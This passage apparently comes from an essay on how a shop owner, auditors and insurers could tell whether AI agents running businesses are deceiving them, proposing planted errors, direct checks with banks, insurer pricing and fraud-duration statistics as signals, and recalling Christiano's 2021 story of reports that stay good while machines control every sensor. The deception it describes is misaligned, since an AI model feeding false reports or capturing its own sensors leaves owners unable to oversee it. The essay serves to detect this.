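| A month with a replacement agent | The replacement can't get into the accounts | The shop runs, perhaps less well |

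If the agent's reports and the outside records never disagree, planted errors help show whether anyone is still checking, as long as the person running the test plants them herself and tells nobody.

For the economy as a whole, it would help to know how often auditors contact banks and customers directly, how many different developers supply the models that large auditors and lenders rely on, and whether insurers charge more to businesses they can't inspect. If insurers do, they still have a way of telling good risks from bad. If they charge everyone the same price without inspecting anyone, they have either found agents very reliable or stopped checking, and the claims they receive over the next few years would show which.

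It would be useful to measure how long frauds last before anyone discovers them, though this leaves out the frauds that nobody has found. If agents were making deception easier, the frauds that come to light should be getting larger and lasting longer. If outsiders were keeping up, there would be many small frauds that are exposed quickly.

None of these figures rules out Christiano's 2021 story, in which the reports stay good until the end. But people in his story could have noticed much earlier that machines were building and repairing all the sensors. The owner can watch for the same thing in her shop by asking who installed each instrument she relies on and who else could read it if the agent were switched off.
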